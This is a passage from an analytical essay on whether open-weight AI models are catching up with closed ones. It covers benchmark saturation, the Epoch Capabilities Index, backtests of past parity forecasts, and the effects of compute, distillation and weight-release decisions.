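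The study's saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish from noise, and near 0 when they are clearly separated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which the study classes as high or very high saturation.

That count depends on how the researchers treated test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculated each error as if the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 97% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 95%, the saturation index is 0.90 (very high) when the test is treated as having 20 questions, but 0.12 (low) when all 400 are counted. When the researchers switched to full test sizes, only 18% of benchmarks stayed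 in the same category, although the overall ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained important when all the factors were analysed together. Larger tests were less saturated because they can detect smaller differences. Benchmarks written by experts were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

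Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Private questions may still make measurements of the gap between open and closed models more accurate before a benchmark saturates, but the study did not examine this.

The index also uses only the top five models. If all five are closed, a saturated benchmark can still separate them from an open model that scores much lower. Saturation becomes a problem for measuring the gap when the best open model is also close to the ceiling.

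### Changing the version of an index

Organisations that combine benchmarks into an index replace saturated tests with harder ones and remove faulty tests. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded code changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Each change makes the current ranking more informative, but scores from before and after it are not directly comparable.

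The Artificial Analysis scores for 2026 seem to contain such a break. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used. In November, its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, and the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. A harder edition of the index is a much more likely explanation than a decline in open models. A line from June's best open score to November's would show open models losing 5 points.

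Replacing a saturated test can also make the published gap jump. If the index in the worked example used the old test until month 24 and the test four units harder from then on, the published gap would be 23, 23, 7 and then 23 points again. A reader might mistake this last rise for a sudden leap by closed models. Replacing only some of an index's tests causes a smaller jump, because each new test reveals part of the gap that saturated tests had hidden.

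Multiplying old scores by a conversion factor doesn't repair the series, because no single factor fits every date. In month 24, a 3-point gap on the old test equals 23 points on the new one, but in month 6 a 23-point gap on the old test would have equalled only 3 on the new one because both groups would have scored near zero. Rescoring every past model on the latest edition keeps the method consistent, but it pushes the early models into the flat bottom of the curve, as happened with the 2023 models on yaroslavvb's tracker.

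### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A better solution is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The ECI does this with a form of item response theory, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out in detail. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the study. Their equation adds one element to the logistic curve:

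score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses ARC-AGI and WeirdML, two benchmarks of equal difficulty, as an example. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, closed models would cross that range in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

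A benchmark's slope also affects the score gap. Two models with ECI scores of 145 and 150 would be expected to differ by 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML.

Models with scores on more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B is new, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% on A has an ability of 2. If it scores 50% on B, then B's difficulty must be 2. Another model that scores 73% on B has an ability of 3, even if it has no score on A. B can therefore extend the scale once A is saturated. The real calculation fits all the scores at once because actual results never agree this neatly.

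Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so most models had scores on only a few of the tests. They excluded any model with three or fewer scores. Their method makes no assumption about how ability grows over time, so a straight trend in the results comes from the data. It does assume that one number can describe a model's ability and that every benchmark runs from 0 to 100%, though they note that guessing can raise the minimum score and errors can lower the maximum.

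They tested the method in several ways:

- They dropped random groups of benchmarks and refitted the model 100 times. The frontier's growth had a median of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.
- They checked the abilities against METR's task horizons. After fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models, they tested it on the rest and found that ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.
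- They fitted a straight line to the frontier using only data up to September 2024. It slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off.
- They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well.

The last result is reassuring about the overall trend but less so about scores near the top. On the logistic curve, scores of 98% and 95% are about one unit apart. On a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint, they are only 0.12 units apart. The data don't show which is right, so the size of a gap measured mainly on nearly saturated tests depends on which one the analyst chooses. The choice matters much less if the same models have also scored between about 20% and 80% on a harder test.

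Epoch AI's current version of the ECI accounts for saturation. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's range. It also replaces the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible abilities for each model.

### What joint estimation leaves unsolved

The result still depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at identifying locations from images.

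When the researchers dropped random benchmarks, the frontier's growth rate varied by about 20% either way. That is a modest error for one trend, but 20% of 14 ECI points a year is nearly 3 points, almost as large as the closing speed of 3.2 points a year in the long-window parity forecast. Some of the error would cancel, because removing a benchmark changes the open and closed rates together. But the test covered only the overall frontier, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change.

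Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers had reported than on others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it equals about 3 points on the ECI scale, which is not negligible compared with an average open–closed gap of 8. Because the analysis combined all the models, we can't tell from it whether open developers benefit more than closed ones.

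The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* says it may revisit those values. Different values would stretch or shift the whole scale evenly, which would not change the date at which two lines cross. A different statistical model could stretch the scale unevenly, which would change that date. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The ECI's close relationship with task horizons is some evidence that its intervals reflect a regularity outside the statistical model, but it is strongest where both measures have plenty of data.

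The ECI avoids the large breaks that occur when an index replaces its tests, but its old scores still shift whenever Epoch AI refits the models, so all the scores in a series have to come from the same edition.

Capability scores are least certain for the strongest models, where a parity forecast needs the most precision. In the May 2026 edition, Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extended 3.6 points below its score and 8.1 above. Kimi K2.6's interval was similarly lopsided, while the interval for Llama 2 70B, from 2023, extended about 4 points each way. Saturation can produce this pattern, because a score of 98% on an easy test rules out low ability but is compatible with almost any high ability. The upper limits will stay imprecise until evaluators have harder tests.

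New benchmarks take time to reduce the distortion from saturation. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them are still in the flat bottom of the curve. The method may then overestimate the ability of a model that does fairly well on one of them. Closed models are usually the first to do well on hard tests, so this could temporarily exaggerate their lead. The gap would then appear to narrow as more scores came in and the difficulty estimates fell.

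## How have earlier forecasts and extrapolations turned out?

By early 2024, analysts were drawing separate trend lines for open and closed models, which can now be checked against almost three years of results. The trend lines correctly predicted that open models would improve quickly, but were much less reliable about what would happen once open models had nearly caught up.

### The MMLU charts of 2024

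ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), an investment firm's annual report, charts MMLU scores from 2018 to 9 January 2024. It draws one trend line through the open models that were the best when released and another through the closed ones. ARK concluded that open models were on balance improving faster, helped recently by models from China. The slide gives no date for parity, but if the lower line is steeper, the two lines must eventually cross.

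Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning engineer, shared a chart on Twitter of models' progress. Interconnects' *The end of the “best open LLM”* adapted it in April 2024 to highlight Llama 2, Mixtral and DBRX, each of which the newsletter had named the best open model in turn. The post attributed most of the previous 18 months' gains to more computing power. Open developers had been training on far less data than closed ones, so part of their rapid progress came from scaling up training runs that had been small.

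ARK was right about the trend on MMLU itself. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) shows the closed lead falling from 15.9 percentage points in late 2023 to 0.1 at the end of 2024, mainly because of Llama 3.1 and then other strong open models such as DeepSeek V3. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DeepSeek had also effectively matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96% by late 2024, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026).

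But parity on MMLU was weak evidence of parity in general. In Epoch AI's results on GPQA-Diamond, o1 was 20 points ahead of the best open model at the end of 2024. Extending the MMLU line another year would also have put open models almost 16 points ahead of closed ones, though the test was already close to saturated.

The choice of test affected the forecast even within a single year. Stanford HAI published exact gaps between the best American and Chinese models on four tests. These models are a rough substitute for closed and open models. The last column extends a straight line through each pair of gaps.

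| Test | Gap, end of 2023 | Gap, end of 2024 | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points | January 2025 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points | January 2025 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points | February 2025 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points | Mid-2026 |

An analyst at the start of 2025 could have forecast parity within days or in a year and a half, depending on the test.

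### Where Mozilla's figures come from

In 2026, the newspaper Business Standard published a different series of gaps in its coverage of Mozilla's report on open-source AI. According to the article, closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and 0.5 in August 2024. The gap was close to zero after DeepSeek released R1 and had since widened to 3.3 points, described in the article as the average across leading industry benchmarks.

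The figures match ones in Stanford HAI's annual reports. There, they are percentage differences between ratings on the Arena, not percentage points from an average of benchmarks. The Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that a 100-point lead means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time.

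Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the August 2024 and latest figures, and the 8.04% comes from the 2025 edition. The win rates below come from the standard chess rating formula.

| Date | Edition | Closed lead in rating points | Closed lead in % | Expected closed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2026 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| January 2024 | 2025 | Not stated | 8.04% | About 63% |
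| August 2024 | 2026 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |

The two readings for February 2025 differ because the ratings changed between editions. In the 2025 edition, a Google model led with 1,385 and DeepSeek had 1,362. In the 2026 edition, o1 had 1,405 and R1 had 1,400. The newer edition uses ratings exported in March 2026 with "style control" on, a setting that adjusts for how an answer's length and formatting affect votes. It presents the 5-point gap as one between America and China, but the gap is also between a closed model, o1, and an open one, R1.

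Stanford HAI gives the latest lead as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another. Dividing the 49-point lead by the open model's rating of 1,454 gives 3.4%, and dividing it by the closed model's 1,503 gives 3.3%. Neither percentage means much, because the zero on a chess-style rating scale is arbitrary. If the Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same lead would be nearly 11% of the open model's rating, even though voters' preferences hadn't changed.

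The mislabelled unit has made the trend hard to follow. In July 2026 Mozilla announced that the gap had "narrowed to just 3%". This is probably the Arena figure. If so, the gap had narrowed since 2023 but had grown to several times its August 2024 size, and Stanford HAI wrote in its own summary that it "reopened". In September Mozilla wrote that the best open model was three points behind, but those were points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The same page gives a gap of five points on the ECI. A line through the 3% and the three points would be flat but meaningless, because the two figures appear to come from different measures.

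### A backtest of the Arena gap

A backtest makes a forecast using only the data available at some past date and compares it with what happened next. In August 2024, an analyst with Mozilla's first two figures would have seen the gap fall from 8.04% to 0.5% in seven months, or by about 1.08 percentage points a month. At that rate, the gap would have reached zero two weeks later, and open models would have been 6% ahead by February 2025. But closed models were still ahead that month, by 0.4% or 1.7%.

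Since those two figures come from different editions, a fairer test uses only the 2026 edition and rating points. Closed models' lead fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, or 11.1 points a month. The table compares a straight line through those two readings with the simplest alternative, that the gap stays at its August 2024 value. Negative numbers mean that open models lead.

| | February 2025 | March 2026 |
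|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | −60 | −205 |
| No-change forecast | 7 | 7 |
| Actual closed lead | 5 | 49 |

By March 2026 the linear extrapolation was off by about 250 points. It implied that voters would prefer the best open model in about three-quarters of comparisons, but they preferred the best closed model in 57%. The no-change forecast was off by only 42 points, partly because of its starting date. A no-change forecast made in May 2023 for August 2024 would have been off by 167 points.

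A linear extrapolation from the data in the 2025 edition would also have been wrong. The gap shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, or about half a point a month, which puts parity in early summer 2025. Nine months after that, closed models led by more than 3%.

Timing explains this failure better than saturation does, because Arena ratings have no maximum. Voters may still struggle to tell two strong models apart on easy questions. August 2024 came just after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B and just before OpenAI released o1-preview. An analyst who fitted a line that month did so when the gap was at one of its narrowest points, and assumed it would keep shrinking. Stanford HAI attributes the later reversal to new closed models, including o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

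Tunguz, like Cloutier and colleagues, sees a cycle in which open models have caught up with closed ones but never taken a clear lead. He also cautions that the Arena measures people's preferences in open-ended chat rather than skill at reasoning, coding or long tasks. Stanford HAI adds that a high rating may partly reflect developers adapting their models to the Arena.

### Dated forecasts about open models

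Interconnects set one of the earliest targets, writing that for an open model to match GPT-4's benchmark scores within a year, by March or April 2024, would be "a huge achievement". Llama 3.1 405B reached GPT-4's level in July, about three months after that. On the Arena, open developers met the target in April, when Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, became the first openly available model to beat any version of GPT-4 there.

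In November 2024, Epoch AI expected the gap to shrink in 2025 if Meta's next model, Llama 4, was both open and strong. Meta released Llama 4 openly, but it didn't lead the field. Critics accused Meta of using specialised versions to improve its leaderboard rankings, and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. By March 2026, Llama 4's best Arena rating was 1,335, more than 100 points below the leading open model. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba did narrow the gap in the first half of 2025, but this is weak evidence for Epoch AI's reasoning because its condition about Llama 4 wasn't met.

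State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* lists two predictions from an annual report on the industry. One, from autumn 2024, was that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it across a range of reasoning benchmarks. R1 did not clearly do so, but by July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 was about 3 points above o1 on the ECI. Although no open model had yet matched o1 on WeirdML, the prediction didn't require success on every test, so it is reasonable to count it as correct.

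The other prediction, from 2025, was that a major laboratory would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the US administration. It looks at best partly fulfilled. State of AI required the model to be at or near the frontier, and the laboratory to justify the release explicitly in terms of American competitiveness, policy access or national strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did not qualify, because they came out before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had recently returned to open weights, which meets only part of the standard. The leading American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was still about six months behind on Raschka's chart.

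Dborin half-jokingly forecast that open models would reach parity with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured the lag on that date and found it was 93 days. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index from the one Dborin extrapolated, so the test is imperfect, but a three-month miss is too large to attribute to that difference with any confidence. Dborin's flat line through the 18-benchmark average missed by a little less than two months.

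Dborin's forecast of 3 December was also fragile from the start. On yaroslavvb's tracker, which measures the same kind of lag, a line from DeepSeek V3, which was 9.8 months behind, to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. Replacing V4 Pro with GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, moves the projected date more than six months, to March 2027.

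### How forecast errors grow

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) tested whether the results of smaller training runs could predict those of larger ones. Extrapolating across a tenfold increase in computing power gave an average error of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection. Combined scores are easier to forecast because errors on separate tasks partly cancel.

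Even an error of 6 points is large when the gap itself is only a few points. If an analyst forecasts open and closed scores separately, each with a typical error of 6 points, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is about 8.5 points. Owen extrapolated over computing power rather than time, so forecasting by date also requires guessing how much computing power developers will use.

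Farmer and Lafond (2016) studied how errors grow with time in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*. They took historical data on 53 technologies, made forecasts from past dates and compared them with the later data. Their model is a random walk with drift, in which a technology improves at a steady average rate but each year brings a surprise that permanently shifts its level. In the simplest version, with independent surprises, the variance of the forecast error is:

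K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future surprises. The second comes from misestimating the trend, and it is the larger of the two at long horizons because a wrong trend adds the same error every year. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1 times K after one year, 3.2 times K after five and 5.5 times K after ten.

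Surprises have permanent effects in this model, so it fits AI better than an ordinary regression does. After a closed laboratory introduced reasoning models, for example, the frontier didn't return to its old trend line.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, offered a practical remedy. Their method assumes that a trend will gradually flatten, and in tests on 1,001 time series, mostly from business and economics, it was more accurate than a straight trend, especially at longer horizons. If the gap is changing by b points a month, the forecast h months ahead is:

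current gap + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × b

The damping factor φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.8, the next month's change is 80% of the current rate, the month after that is 64%, and the total never exceeds four months of change at the current rate.

Applied to the Arena gap in August 2024, this damped trend puts open models 26 points ahead in February 2025 and 37 ahead in March 2026. The March 2026 forecast is off by 86 points, about a third of the straight line's error but twice the error of assuming no change. Damping limits how far the forecast follows a mistaken trend, but it can't predict that the gap will start growing again, because the forecast always moves in the direction of the recent trend.

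### Do simple trends beat expert judgement?

Defenders of linear extrapolation reply that expert judgment is worse, since experts have often underestimated AI progress. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that in August 2021, professional forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH by the end of June 2022, but the actual best was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. However, MATH was new and had hardly any history to extrapolate, so its result shows that the forecasters were too cautious, not that a straight line would have done better.

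A test by Ho and colleagues supports extrapolating trends more directly. They fitted a straight line to the capability frontier up to September 2024, and it only slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. For a single, well-measured series over about a year, a straight line is a sensible default, and anyone who expects a sharp departure from it should explain why.

That advantage doesn't necessarily apply to the difference between two series. Suppose open models gain 14 points a year and closed models gain 12, with a typical yearly surprise of 3 points for each. If the trend is estimated from five past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an error of about 3.3 points in a one-year forecast for open models. That is small next to an expected gain of 14, so the forecaster can be confident that open models will improve. The gap should shrink by 2 points, but if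 the surprises are independent, the error in that forecast is about 4.6 points, so the gap could easily grow.

Surprises in the progress of open and closed models probably aren't independent, because open developers often adopt methods that closed ones introduced. If the correlation were as high as 0.8, more of the error would cancel, leaving about 2.1 points, which is still slightly larger than the change the forecaster is trying to predict. The correlation may be weakest over short periods, when a closed laboratory has a new method that open developers haven't yet worked out how to copy.

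## What keeps open models close, and could that change?

Open developers have much less computing power than closed ones, yet since early 2025 they have mostly stayed within several months of the frontier. They have kept up by copying methods, training on closed models' answers and renting advanced chips abroad. They have also chosen to release some of their best models openly. Extrapolating from past scores assumes that these conditions will continue, but several were changing by late 2026.

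### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares what companies spend on compute, the processing power they need to develop and run models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison doesn't cover Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the tenfold gap is only a rough guide to the disadvantage of open developers as a group. Having less compute means smaller training runs and fewer experiments, which account for most of the compute spending at AI companies.

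A developer with a tenth of the compute doesn't necessarily fall further behind every year. Suppose a model's ability depends only on effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Let K be closed developers' effective compute divided by open developers', and let g be the factor by which closed developers' effective compute grows each year. The lag in years is then:

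L = log K / log g

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Closed developers' advantage (K) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 5.7 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 20 times | 15.6 months |

A constant advantage K gives a constant lag, however large K is. The lag grows only if K grows, and that depends partly on whether training methods spread. If closed developers doubled the efficiency of their training every year and open developers never learned their methods, K would double every year and the lag would grow by 3.6 months a year. If open developers pick up each improvement after a fixed delay and the ratio of chips doesn't change, K stays the same.

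The history roughly fits the constant case. Epoch AI finds that open models have fallen somewhat further behind in training compute, but tentatively guesses that the gap in total compute between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much. It doesn't have enough data on total budgets to check.

In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand discussed why Chinese developers were keeping up better than Lambert had expected. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, suspects that these developers can build capable models for less money, perhaps because of lower pay or subsidies, or because catching up costs less than pushing the frontier. They also serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their chips free for training. And they had probably gained a lot of computing power over the previous six to nine months, from smuggled chips and from data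 centres in countries such as Malaysia.

Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required suppliers to get an export licence before sending American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. That is little by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, would take 750 H100s about five months. This assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its capacity, and uses Epoch AI's estimate that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

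Moonshot has the most to lose from restrictions on overseas computing. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites anonymous sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027.

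Slower releases lengthen the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at launch as the last. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If no open model beats it before the end of June 2027, open models will be 302 days behind by then. Another developer may well beat it sooner, but Z.ai, the obvious candidate, is also late. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one of Reuters' sources said the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

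Chinese chips could replace some of the lost computing power. Brand thinks the developers of LongCat, a Chinese model, very likely trained it entirely on domestic chips, as they claim. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) at low precision, against 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models. A developer could make up the difference with more chips, if China can manufacture enough. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot believes the capacity available in China could not cover its shortfall.

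### Copying methods

Open developers don't have to invent everything themselves, because they can read published research, hire people from leading laboratories and work out from public information how a closed model was probably built. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

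Epoch AI gives an older example from biology. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, about seven months after Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard set of proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Methods and people move in both directions between open and closed developers, though, which limits how much this movement can shorten the lag. Closed companies read open developers' papers and can study their models in detail, while publishing less about their own. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, and others go the opposite way. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even adjusted for the cost of living, so the best-funded companies have an advantage in hiring.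 Epoch AI doubts that the spread of methods favours open developers enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

### Distillation

Distillation is more useful to open developers than to closed companies. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it benefits from the stronger model's expensive training without paying for that training. The company with the strongest model has no better outside model to learn from.

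The best public data on how well this works comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's answers to train several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. About 4 billion tokens were enough to train them. AIME, like MATH, tests competition mathematics.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
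| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did only 9 points better than guessing on GPQA's science questions. Distillation can therefore look far more powerful on one test than on another. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score by several times, and for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. Epoch's weak guess is that the saving across a broad range of skills is also several times, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it. In the illustration above, a threefold saving would cut the lag from 12 months to 6.3.

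Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the lag. Lambert thinks it might gain a developer a few months in a specific domain, and that it is becoming less important because of how companies now train models. Distillation mostly helps with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. But the strongest capabilities now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures.

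The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a developer can use a strong closed model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so having a top closed model grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. He also points out that researchers comparing teachers for supervised fine-tuning haven't found the strongest model to be the best teacher. Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough, everyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its answers, but nobody has done so.

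Closed companies say their models are being distilled on an enormous scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's later figures, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), are much higher.

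| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

These counts are a poor guide to what the developers gained. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Lambert and Brand rank Moonshot and Zhipu as the leading open developers, ahead of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The counts also include only exchanges with Claude from accounts that Anthropic linked to a company.

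On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless but also defended distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that the accusations show a double standard. Moonshot had already told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. K3 could have benefited from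 both distillation and those changes.

The best evidence that distillation matters is a Reuters report that stronger safeguards against it at OpenAI and Anthropic helped to delay GLM-5.5 and also slowed Moonshot. But Reuters' sources are anonymous and the developers were also short of chips, so it's unclear how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

The safeguards may not hold either. In July, Uren (2026) doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the US could stop distillation, and Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A block works only if every company with a strong public model takes part.

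Copying of either kind can bring a developer close to the leader but not past it. Even a developer that understood a new closed model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months. A developer that only copied would therefore stay about three months behind unless the best closed models stopped improving. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a stronger claim, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us".

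That would follow only if Chinese developers did no research of their own. DeepSeek has developed influential methods, including the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. A company that has caught up cheaply also needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead. Still, many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with far more compute.

### The decision to publish weights

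A strong model reduces the gap only if its owner publishes the weights, and owners sometimes change their minds about doing so. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta later withheld the weights of Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model of that generation, and released Muse Spark as a closed model. In April 2026, it reportedly still planned to offer open versions eventually. The Chinese company Baidu made the opposite change and released ERNIE 4.5 as an open model, citing DeepSeek's example.

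Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its models but often kept the best ones closed. In July 2026, shortly after President Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a speech, it announced that its next large model would have open weights. By November, its larger Qwen 4 model was available only through Alibaba's own service.

Even developers that release their weights may do so long after announcing a model. RedMonk's September analysis, as summarised by @IT, found that Chinese developers usually release weights 10 to 14 days after the announcement, while American developers often take more than 100 days. The delays have been getting longer, and are increasingly due to commercial considerations rather than safety reviews. Kimi K3's delay of 11 days and GLM-5.3's of two weeks are typical for China. Raschka counts K3 as 95 days behind based on the date its weights were released, so the delay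 accounts for a little over a tenth of its lag. If American companies took the lead in open models and kept their present habits, the wait for the weights alone could exceed three months.

Some companies have also made their licences stricter. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max while offering a much smaller one under the permissive Apache licence. Tencent has loosened its terms, releasing a recent Hunyuan model under Apache after earlier licences excluded users in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Stricter terms don't affect the measured gap, because evaluators can still download the weights, but the gap is wider in practice for a company that can't legally use the best open model.

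Money is one reason for these restrictions. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, so its developer has to compete with companies that paid nothing to train it. Hindustan Times reported in July that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Large companies can use an open model to sell something else, as Nvidia does with chips and Alibaba with cloud services. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business, though the Chinese government supports several developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion.

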